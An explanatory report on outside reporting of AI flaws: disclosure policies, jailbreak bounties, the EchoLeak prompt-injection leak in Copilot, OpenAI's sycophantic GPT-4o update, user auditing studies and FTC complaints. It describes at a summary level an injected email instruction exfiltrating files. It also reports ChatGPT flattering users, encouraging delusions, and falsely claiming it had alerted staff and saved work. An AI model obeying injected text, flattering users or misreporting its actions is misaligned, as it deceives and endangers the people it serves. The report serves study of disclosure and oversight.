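# How outsiders report AI flaws and misuse: user feedback, researcher disclosure, external evaluations and audits

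## What can outsiders report about an AI system, and to whom?

In outside reporting, people who neither build nor run an AI system report its flaws or misuse. These people include ordinary users, people affected by a system they have never used, independent researchers, evaluators a company invites to run tests, and auditors. They can report to the model's developer, the business that built a product on the model, a coordinating body that passes findings between companies, a public database of AI failures, or an authority such as a regulator.

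Most of the methods come from software security. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, describe some 30 years of established practice there, but AI has nothing as settled. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and concluded that flaw reporting for AI is "decades behind" its software counterpart. They were designing their own reporting tool, which gave them some reason to find fault with existing ones. But their conclusion is consistent with a simple count by Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, which found that 36% of 264 firms selling AI products offered no public channel for reporting a vulnerability.

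### Flaw, vulnerability, misuse, incident

A flaw is any property of an AI system that causes or permits unwanted behaviour or harm. It need not involve security. For example, a homework helper that invents book titles has a flaw. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to make the system break its security or safety rules, as when a shop's chatbot gives out a stranger's address if the question is worded a certain way. Misuse is the use of a working AI system to cause harm. A fraudster who imitates a grandson's voice on the phone misuses a voice generator that may have no fault. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it, as when a pharmacy's AI assistant gives the wrong dose and the customer falls ill, or the pharmacist catches the mistake at the counter.

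A single event can involve a flaw, a vulnerability, misuse and an incident. Suppose an AI office assistant reads its user's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to send a confidential file to an outside address. The assistant follows the instruction because it cannot reliably distinguish what its user wants from what a stranger has written. This is a flaw, and it is also a vulnerability because the stranger can exploit it. The stranger misuses the assistant by sending the message, and the resulting leak is an incident.

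Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a real case of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, one crafted email could exploit it without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the fault and that its customers were unaffected. By that account, EchoLeak was a flaw and a vulnerability, with no known misuse. Whether it was also an incident depends on the definition. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and uses "hazard" for potential harm, so EchoLeak would count as a hazard, as would a near miss at the pharmacy counter.

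These distinctions matter because many channels accept only one category. The main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), covers weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. EchoLeak exposed private data, so it qualified and has a CVE number. A hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men does not obviously fit. Cattell and colleagues proposed the word "flaw" for such cases, defined as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. This definition gives whoever writes the statement of intent a lot of influence over what counts as a flaw, which is one reason they also wanted an independent panel to settle disputes.

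### Five kinds of report

| | Who starts it | Access | Evidence | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User feedback | A user, often with one click | The public product | A rating or label on one response | Usually nobody |
| Complaint | A user or affected person who wants something put right | Their own experience; sometimes no access to the system | An account of what happened, with letters or screenshots | The company, or an authority with power over the matter |
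| Flaw report | A researcher, or a user who has traced the problem | Usually the public product or programming interface | A description of the flaw and how to repeat it | The developer, so far as its own policy promises a reply |
| External evaluation | An evaluator, often by agreement with the company | Anything from the public product to unreleased models | Test results | The company, under whatever terms the two agreed |
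| Audit | The company, a customer or a legal duty | Often internal records, systems and staff | A conclusion measured against a claim, rule or standard | The company to the auditor; the auditor to those who rely on the conclusion |

The same problem can fall into several of these categories. A tenant rejected by a screening tool may complain about that decision. A researcher who runs 500 invented applications through the same tool and shows that it scores one group lower can file a flaw report. A company that sends both to the same inbox will probably handle one of them badly, because the tenant wants the decision changed and the researcher wants the tool changed.

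Evaluation and audit overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a claim is true. An audit can involve both, but it must also provide assurance to somebody else. That assurance is stronger the more the auditor can check without taking the company's word.

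Sources also differ on how independent a "third party" must be. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call contracted testers "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for people with no contract. Brundage and colleagues count an outside body as a third party even if it works under an agreement with the company, provided that it is free of the company's influence. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, so it is a third party under the second definition but not the first.

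The last column of the table is the weakest in practice. Piao and colleagues found a commitment to respond to reports in 65% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI and 31% of those that did not. Some set a deadline, such as 90 days, while others promised a reply as soon as possible.

### The life of a report

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Reports about AI systems go through much the same steps, but reproducing the behaviour and retesting after a fix take enough extra work to count as separate steps. Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) makes this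 point about software reports and says that delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and remediation need to be measured separately. For example, a company could acknowledge every report it receives without fixing any of the reported problems.

People discover problems by accident or by looking for them. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service forbidding reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter researchers from looking.

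Someone who finds a problem with an AI system needs somewhere to report it. Most firms without a reporting channel are not well known. Piao and colleagues found no channel at 8% of companies that provide their own models, compared with 68% of data-science platforms. Even where channels exist, people may not know about them. Longpre and colleagues met many AI researchers who were unaware of the ones OpenAI and Anthropic provide. Only 3 of the 12 systems they compared accept anonymous reports.

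User feedback tends to fail here because the form doesn't let users report all they know. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, tested whether Google's feedback button could be used to report a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. They could label the answer unsafe but could not describe the method that had produced it, and they got no acknowledgement.

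During triage, staff sort reports by validity, severity and who must act. Many flaw reports go no further, whether or not they are true, because the company's rules exclude the subject. Piao and colleagues found that 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. The figure was one in seven for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and nine out of nine for unauthorised access to data. Companies justified exclusions by arguing that the behaviour was expected, had no clear security impact, could not be reproduced consistently, carried little risk or had no direct fix. A security team may fairly decline a report for some of these reasons, but someone should still handle it. In a public database of AI incidents, the same researchers found that most recorded events concerned harmful content rather than the technical weaknesses that the policies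 favour.

An engineer tries to reproduce the reported problem. According to Longpre and colleagues, this requires knowing the model, its version, how the finder accessed it and sometimes the country, but most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Complaints are least useful at this step. Someone who was refused a loan can describe the refusal, but will seldom know which model was involved or what data it used.

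External evaluations usually reach the stage of getting a flaw fixed, since the evaluator already knows whom to contact, but they can stall there. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetable and do not guarantee to act. This is one organisation's experience, though it has better contacts than most.

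CERT/CC lists confirming the fix among the reporter's tasks, but with AI services the reporter often cannot do so properly. Users do not see which version they are using, as Cattell and colleagues note. When the bad behaviour stops, an outsider therefore has trouble telling whether the flaw was fixed or just failed to appear by chance.

The last stage is disclosure, when the finder, the company or both tell the public. In the EchoLeak case, Aim Security reported the fault in January 2025, and it was disclosed about five months later, after Microsoft had finished the repair. This is roughly how coordinated disclosure is meant to work, though it was slow. Audits face other problems at this stage. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information, and that a conclusion that was accurate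 at the time may mislead within days or weeks because the system has changed.

### Why software methods fit only partly

An ordinary software bug sits in code that an engineer can find and change. The same input usually produces the same failure, so the finder can repeat the test after the fix. Several of these points do not hold for flaws in AI models.

A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that produces a dangerous answer once may produce harmless ones on later tries. If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, an engineer who tries the prompt ten times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it (0.98 to the tenth power), and needs roughly 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A company that closes reports because it could not reproduce them will therefore close some true ones. This is why Longpre and Appel want reports about outputs to state how often the behaviour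 appears.

How often a failure occurs does not settle the matter either, because people expect models to make some mistakes. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, a report of one missed email is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed emails may change little, but an easy recipe for getting past the filter calls for action. Other failures are unacceptable even once. Where a failure falls between these extremes has to be judged case by case.

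Harm may also depend on who is using the system. Advice on fasting that is harmless to most readers can be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and a model that passed a bias audit may still be biased against a group the auditor did not examine. Software security teams tend to ask whether an attacker can reach other people's accounts or data. Google applied a similar test when it told researchers that it rejects jailbreak reports because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That test is sensible for stolen data, but it works badly when a model gives a user instructions for hurting somebody else, because the harm occurs outside the session.

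People disagree about how severe AI flaws are, and they have no generally agreed scale for judging them. Software has a common scoring system for vulnerabilities, but AI developers mostly grade jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who add that a low grade protects the developer's reputation. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has recently published a shared scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Reports sometimes overstate a problem, too. Cattell and colleagues point out that someone can collect a damning-looking set of mistakes from a content-moderation system that is performing within its known error rate, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the reporter or the developer is right.

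A flaw may be transferable, meaning that other developers' systems have it too. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about such attacks, called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen different products. Conventional software companies also share vulnerabilities because they share components, but they have coordinators who notify the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports of AI flaws often go to a single vendor, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass them on to competitors. The finder has to report the flaw to each company separately or leave the others exposed.

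Repairing a flaw may also require the developer to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose, all of which affect more of the system than replacing a few lines of code. How much of an obstacle this is remains disputed. Google has defended its lack of a jailbreak disclosure programme by saying that fixes take long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both claims can be right about different flaws, because a filter placed in front of a model may quickly stop a known trick but will not remove the model's bias.

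### The case for outsiders, and what worries companies

One argument for outside reporting is that users have more varied experience than developers, who cannot foresee every setting in which people will use a general-purpose system. A nurse, a benefits claimant or a speaker of a language the test team does not know will use it in ways no one at the company tried, and some flaws, such as racial bias in medical imaging, may come to light only once the system is in use. Another argument is that outsiders are independent. A company decides whether its own product is safe enough while it is also trying to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. They also note that British and American government institutes tested models before release and found problems that the developers then addressed. The British institute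 and the National Cyber Security Centre extend the argument to paid reporting. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports their view that bounties for defeating AI safeguards could help much as disclosure has helped ordinary software.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about outside reports, and the easiest to document is the burden of invalid ones. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the curl software project, reported in early 2024 that AI-generated vulnerability submissions were increasingly disrupting its security work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) discusses this case. A language model can produce a plausible report in seconds, but the recipient still has to reproduce the conditions to check it. This evidence comes from a software project, not an AI company, but a developer with hundreds of millions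 of users has good reason to expect the same problem. The burden is a better reason to ask reporters for stronger evidence than to have no reporting channel.

Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny but accept that many details about safety and security should stay confidential. They propose letting auditors see such material under restrictions and publish only their conclusions. The non-disclosure agreements in bug bounties can be much more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons bar participants from publishing without consent, and that Anthropic's terms cover even flaws it has already resolved.

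The strongest concern is that disclosure could help attackers, and the reformers share it. Nobody in this debate thinks it is safe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer can respond. Longpre and colleagues also concede that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and they designed their tool to keep no copies of reports. People still disagree about how long a finder should stay silent and who should decide. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies also worry about liability, because a written report proves that the developer knew of a danger and a plaintiff might later use it to show negligence. They offer this as a possible explanation for unanswered reports, but they do not show that any company has ignored one for that reason.

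## What do AI companies do with users' ratings and complaints?

The quickest way to tell an AI company that something went wrong is to press a button in its product. Most chatbots show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down beside each answer, and some have a separate report button for content that looks illegal or dangerous. A support form lets users describe the problem and works best for billing and account issues. If the company closes a user's account, the user may also be able to appeal.

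Users also give feedback without meaning to. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, includes a router that decides which of several models answers a question. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company keeps training the router on signals such as when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Someone who switches to the slower model because the fast one got a sum wrong is giving feedback, probably without knowing it.

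A company can use ratings and complaints as training data, to push a model towards answers that people rate highly, or as warnings that something needs investigating. Training needs many simple signals, so one odd rating hardly matters. A single message may be enough to warn the company of a problem, but somebody has to read it. A thumbs-down without a comment is usable in training but nearly useless as a warning, because the engineer who sees it cannot tell whether the answer was dangerous, wrong or too long.

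### How a thumbs-up gets into a model

OpenAI described its process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which it published on 2 May 2025 after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

Engineers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on good example answers, written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. The company also has to decide how much each signal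 counts.

An invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If approval has weight *w* and quality has the rest, then

total reward = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval

The honest reply scores higher when *w* is 0.2 (0.72 to 0.66), and the flattering reply overtakes it at about 0.29, leading by 0.72 to 0.64 when *w* is 0.4. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants a flattering model. OpenAI's real system uses more signals than this example, and the company did not give their weights.

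### Why a rating is a poor safety report

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when they read it. The answer may still cause harm later or harm somebody else, and sometimes the user likes it for the same reason it is harmful. For example, a man who is becoming convinced that strangers are following him would probably like a chatbot to agree with him. A thumbs-down is also ambiguous, since a user may press it because the model gave dangerous advice or because it rightly refused to give any.

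Rating is also optional. The people who do it may be unusually pleased or annoyed, and their ratings are weak evidence about everyone else. Someone in serious distress may have no interest in rating the conversation.

Averages also hide rare problems. In April 2025 OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that badly affected one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people. But a trial with 10,000 randomly chosen users would have about a 37% chance of including none of them, and if it included one or two, their ratings would not visibly change the average.

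### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI received an early warning in emails that seemed to praise ChatGPT. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reprinted from The New York Times, describes a wave of puzzling emails sent to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other company leaders in March 2025. The senders wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was helping them with mysteries of the universe. These emails came before the April update, so the update cannot have been the whole cause of the senders' experiences.

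The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added the thumbs ratings from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI had found each change beneficial individually. In its 2 May account, it concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment. It did not report retraining the model without the ratings, so their exact contribution remains unknown.

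Before release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, which gave a small number of users the new version and compared their behaviour with that of users on the old one. The measures included thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The New York Times report, as reprinted in Khaleej Times, adds that the winning version was called HH internally, and that four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass a test that relied partly on those ratings.

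OpenAI's own specialists were less happy. Experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, an exercise the company calls a "vibe check". Accounts differ on what they reported. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, though some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the Times report, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it. If that is right, OpenAI's account understated the warning. In both accounts, staff raised doubts and the company launched anyway because the users in the trial had liked the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

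OpenAI also had no test that measured sycophancy before launch. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but the company had not yet added that work to its release process.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage, user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday it had decided the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

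Users' complaints clearly played a part in the withdrawal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes it to reports of fawning replies, even to messages that gave no reason to agree, and OpenAI thanked "everyone who’s spoken up about this". OpenAI did not separate the influence of the complaints from that of its internal signals, so their relative importance is harder to judge. It also did not disclose how many complaints it received, how many of them its staff read, or whether they came through its own forms or from social media posts. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the formal channels worked or whether the company reacted to public embarrassment.

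### What OpenAI promised, and what it has shown since

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, soon after the withdrawal. The company wrote that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to let more users test models before release and to offer a choice of default personalities. Willison (2025) criticised that explanation as relatively thin but welcomed OpenAI's second post, which he compared to the reports engineers write after a service fails.

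OpenAI made firmer commitments in its second account. It said that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could stop a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, run an early trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback. It would also announce small updates and explain their known limitations. It had said little about this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

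Later documents give partial evidence that OpenAI followed through. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65–80% between the default model of 15 August and an update of 3 October. OpenAI had also created tests for emotional reliance, a subject it had admitted in May was missing from its release process. This is progress on measurement, though OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and used language models to grade the answers.

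The promise to block a launch over bad behaviour is much harder to check, because a published test result shows only that somebody ran a test, not that a worse result would have stopped the release. The promise about long-term satisfaction is also hard to check. OpenAI never promised to stop training on what users provide, and it still does. The *GPT-5.5* system card lists information from users among the model's training data, and the GPT-5 router learns from users' preferences. To judge whether short-term approval still counts for too much, an outsider would need to know the weights given to different signals in training, or see the results of an experiment that varied them.

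Commercial pressure is also a reason for doubt, because a company that wants people to come back every day has some incentive to keep its model agreeable, whatever its safety staff advise. The Decoder, again citing the Times, reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT.

### Users who test a system together

Ratings leave out most of what a user knows about a problem. Since about 2021, researchers have studied whether users could provide more, especially if they worked together. They call this "auditing", in a looser sense than an audit against a fixed standard. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) quotes a definition of an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying a system and drawing conclusions from its output.

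Shen and colleagues, in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), proposed that ordinary users already do a kind of auditing. They analysed several real cases in which people noticed harmful behaviour in a system they used every day, tried to understand it and drew attention to it. They argued that such users can find problems that centrally organised audits miss, even without knowing how the algorithm works. The cases show that users can find problems, but not how often they miss one or wrongly blame the algorithm, because the study covered only cases that attracted attention.

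Other researchers built tools to make the process less haphazard. Lam and colleagues developed IndieLabel for people without technical training who want to examine a sentiment classifier, a model that judges the tone of a text. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), the user labels a small number of examples and the tool predicts how that person would label the rest of the dataset. It uses collaborative filtering, the way a film service guesses one customer's taste from the choices of similar customers. This saves users a lot of work, but most of the labels are guesses about what the user thinks.

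The most detailed evidence on what user feedback companies can use comes from *WeAudit*, by Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025). They watched 11 people, aged 18 to 80, look for harmful results in an image generator, and interviewed seven AI industry practitioners about what they needed from users. They then built a website where users can compare the pictures produced by two prompts, look at worked examples, write structured reports and discuss other people's reports.

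In the main study, 45 students at an American university tested Stable Diffusion, a widely available image generator. After a short introduction, they worked alone for 40 minutes and then held a group discussion. They could continue testing for three more weeks. They wrote 164 reports. The researchers then recruited 84 crowdworkers to check whether the reports were clear and whether a reader could see why the student found the images harmful.

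Comparing the results of different prompts was especially useful, and 74% of the reports did this. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people" and noticing that they were of much lower quality. A thumbs-down on one image could not have recorded this flaw, because it lay in the difference between two sets of images.

Students who looked at more worked examples also reported more problems for each prompt they tried (a correlation of 0.77). The examples may not have caused the difference, since more diligent students may have done more of both. One drawback was that students who had read many examples often submitted small variations on them. Of the 205 tags that students used for affected groups, 37% concerned race and 32% gender, and no report combined income with age, for instance. A company that relied on volunteers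 would learn mostly about the subjects that volunteers think of first.

Deng and colleagues showed the resulting reports to ten practitioners who evaluate generative AI as part of their jobs. All of them found the reports useful for understanding and reducing harms. They particularly valued users' answers about why an output was harmful and to whom, and three contrasted the reports with the preference data they usually get from users. One also liked a box users could tick if a harm affected them personally, because it would make a report more credible without the company having to collect demographic details. The practitioners worried about how to analyse so much free text. However, they were reviewing a prototype and imagining how they might use it, and the study did not track whether any report led to a model being fixed.

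Park and colleagues, several of whom work at eBay, built on WeAudit by adding AI assistants. The assistants suggest things to try, point out possible failures and draft the report, but a person makes the final judgement. The researchers asked 71 people to test a shopping chatbot with and without this help. With it, the average share of attempts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of approaches. But they often accepted the software's assessments and drafts with few changes. If that became common, a company would receive more reports, but they would contain less of the human judgement it wanted from users.

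They also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what the testers had and had not covered and whether a failure could be reproduced after a fix. The practitioners also wanted the AI assistants themselves to be evaluated. Four people cannot represent an industry, but their requests would apply equally well to thumbs-down clicks, which don't show what users have tested or how to reproduce what went wrong.

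### Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission

Some users complain to a government agency instead. In the United States, this is often the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and collects complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel. Journalists have obtained some complaints about chatbots through public records requests.

Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covers 93 complaints about ChatGPT that the FTC received over about a year, ending in the summer of 2025. Many were about ordinary consumer problems, such as trouble cancelling a subscription or money lost to a fake ChatGPT site. Others were about bad advice. One person's dog fell ill after ChatGPT gave feeding instructions, and another person had burning skin after following its directions for cleaning a washing machine.

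The most serious complaints were about mental health. A user in Virginia wrote that they had gone more than 24 hours without sleep after ChatGPT produced stories about assassination threats and, when asked, told the user they were real. A mother in Utah reported that ChatGPT was telling her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, to stop taking his medication. A rating button would not have helped her, because she was not the one using the chatbot. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for the company.

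According to a complaint from Pennsylvania, a user asked ChatGPT to save several days of writing and was repeatedly told that it had alerted human staff and was contacting them every hour. The complaint says it had contacted nobody and saved nothing. A chatbot that falsely claims to have alerted staff can stop a user from trying to reach them another way, so this is a flaw in the reporting channel as well as in the product.

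FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints against companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Several Anthropic customers objected to usage limits on paid plans, and one had repeatedly tried to reach support staff without getting an answer. Other complainants accused OpenAI of keeping personal data after they had deleted it. In the FTC's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), one paying customer reported losing months of professional work. The 200 complaints may include some of the 93 that Gizmodo obtained, so adding the two figures could count some complaints twice.

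Neither outlet could verify the complaints. Some people who complained about xAI had confused it with unrelated cryptocurrency services. Several who complained about ChatGPT treated its "confession" that it was dangerous or deceptive as evidence, although a chatbot can produce such a statement on request. The counts also don't measure how common a problem is. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide, and most people with a grievance probably never thought of writing to the FTC.

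The complaints also conflict. Some people wrote that ChatGPT's warmth had drawn them into delusion or a false sense of intimacy. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, others complained that the new model had less empathy or that losing the old one had made them ill. One described uncontrollable shaking and a change in psychiatric medication. A company would have had to decide which harms were more serious and how to withdraw a product that some people had come to depend on, and it could not have settled either question by counting complaints.

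The FTC offers little to individuals who complain. Its spokesperson told FedScoop that it does not respond to each complaint, but uses complaints to direct investigations and warn consumers about fraud trends. She would not say whether it was using these complaints to investigate any AI company. The user in Virginia wanted OpenAI to treat the message "not as feedback-but as a formal harm report", and had asked for compensation, a written acknowledgement and contact with a human being, none of which Consumer Sentinel provides.

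In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure, test and monitor their chatbots' harm to children and teenagers. It used a power that allows broad studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and it did not cite consumer complaints as the reason.

A year later, the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, which cited an unnamed person with knowledge of the investigation. In October 2026 the FTC sent subpoenas to both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing and privacy material. Much of the public discussion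 concerns AI systems that broke into other organisations' computers, which is very different from most of what users had written to the FTC about.

Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. These lawsuits are the closest match to the users' complaints. They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot could reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. The courts have not ruled on these claims, and OpenAI points to protections it has added, including parental controls and reminders to take a break. The states have not publicly tied their cases to the complaints in the FTC's database, Consumer Sentinel, although it exists partly to let law enforcement agencies share such information.

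## How are people heard who are affected by an AI system but do not use it?

The mother in Utah who complained to the FTC knew that her son was talking to a chatbot. Many people affected by AI don't know it was used, or find out late. When a family's benefit stops, the letter may not mention that software picked out their file. A rejected job applicant may never learn whether a person read the application. The subject of a fake nude image may hear of it from a classmate after strangers have saved copies.

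People affected by an AI system they do not use lack most of what the usual reporting channels require. They have no account from which to rate an output, and they cannot rerun the system to see whether a different surname would change the result. Derek Mobley, an American who applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, had to infer from timing that a decision was automated. His lawsuit describes a rejection that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The timing suggests that a machine made the decision, but reveals little about why it rejected him.

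It is also hard to judge a system from a single case. Someone wrongly refused a benefit cannot tell whether an official made a mistake or the same rule has led to thousands of other wrong refusals.

### Where an affected person can turn

A person affected by a decision can start by asking the body that made it for a review. That body can reverse a refusal quickly, and the person only has to show that the decision was wrong, not that the AI was flawed. But the body is reviewing its own work, and it can correct one decision without changing the AI system.

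A regulator or ombudsman can demand records the complainant will never see. Ombudsmen can usually only recommend remedies. A court can impose them, but a lawsuit takes money, time and evidence, so campaign groups often bring or support cases on behalf of many people. In 2020 a coalition of Dutch groups persuaded a court in The Hague to stop SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to predict welfare fraud. The coalition did not have to find a family that could prove the software had singled it out.

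Victims of fake images can also ask the site showing the picture to remove it, and they don't need to know which model made it. However, this removes only that copy, and the tool can still make another.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare allowance covers part of what parents pay a nursery or childminder. The tax authority's benefits office paid it in advance and checked afterwards whether parents were entitled to it. If a document was missing or a parent had not paid their full share of the costs, the office often reclaimed the whole year's allowance, which could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

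From 2013 the office used a model that scored applications by their risk of error or fraud, and officials examined the high-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that the scores depended partly on whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and that officials received no explanation of a high score. They therefore could not have explained it to a parent. The model was only part of the scandal. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childminding agency, and the all-or-nothing repayments came from how officials and judges read the law.

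One such group of parents used an agency in Eindhoven, and the benefits office stopped their allowance in 2014. They complained that the money had stopped, that nobody would tell them what proof was missing and that their objections went unanswered. They had no reason to mention an algorithm. They took their objections to the benefits office and then to the courts, where the lawyer Eva González Pérez represented many of them. Her husband ran the agency, and because she had so many of their files, she could see a pattern that no parent could see from one case.

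The courts gave little help for years. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The National Ombudsman acted sooner, publishing a report on 232 of the families in August 2017. He called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation, which the tax authority did not promptly pay. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, had given her managers similar advice in a memo in March 2017, and they had not followed it.

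Political pressure grew after journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws covered the story and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents. In November 2019 a government advisory committee found that the office had treated the Eindhoven parents with institutional bias, and the responsible junior minister resigned the next month. The data protection authority concluded in July 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In December a parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the benefits office. The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and resigned on 15 January 2021.

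By then more than six years had passed since the office stopped the Eindhoven payments, and almost three and a half since the ombudsman had found in the parents' favour. The parents had used the proper channels and described the harm accurately. Their complaints became hard to ignore once a lawyer, an ombudsman and then journalists had collected many of them. Establishing what part nationality had played required people with the power to demand records.

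### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into his social network X. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that after a new image-editing feature appeared in late December 2025, users found they could ask Grok to undress people in photographs. Grok posted many of the results publicly. Victims could therefore see what had happened, unlike the Dutch parents, and outsiders could count the images.

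Within days, AI Forensics, a European non-profit, began a count that drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, 53% of the images the group studied showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, though Google's Gemini, another AI model, estimated the ages.

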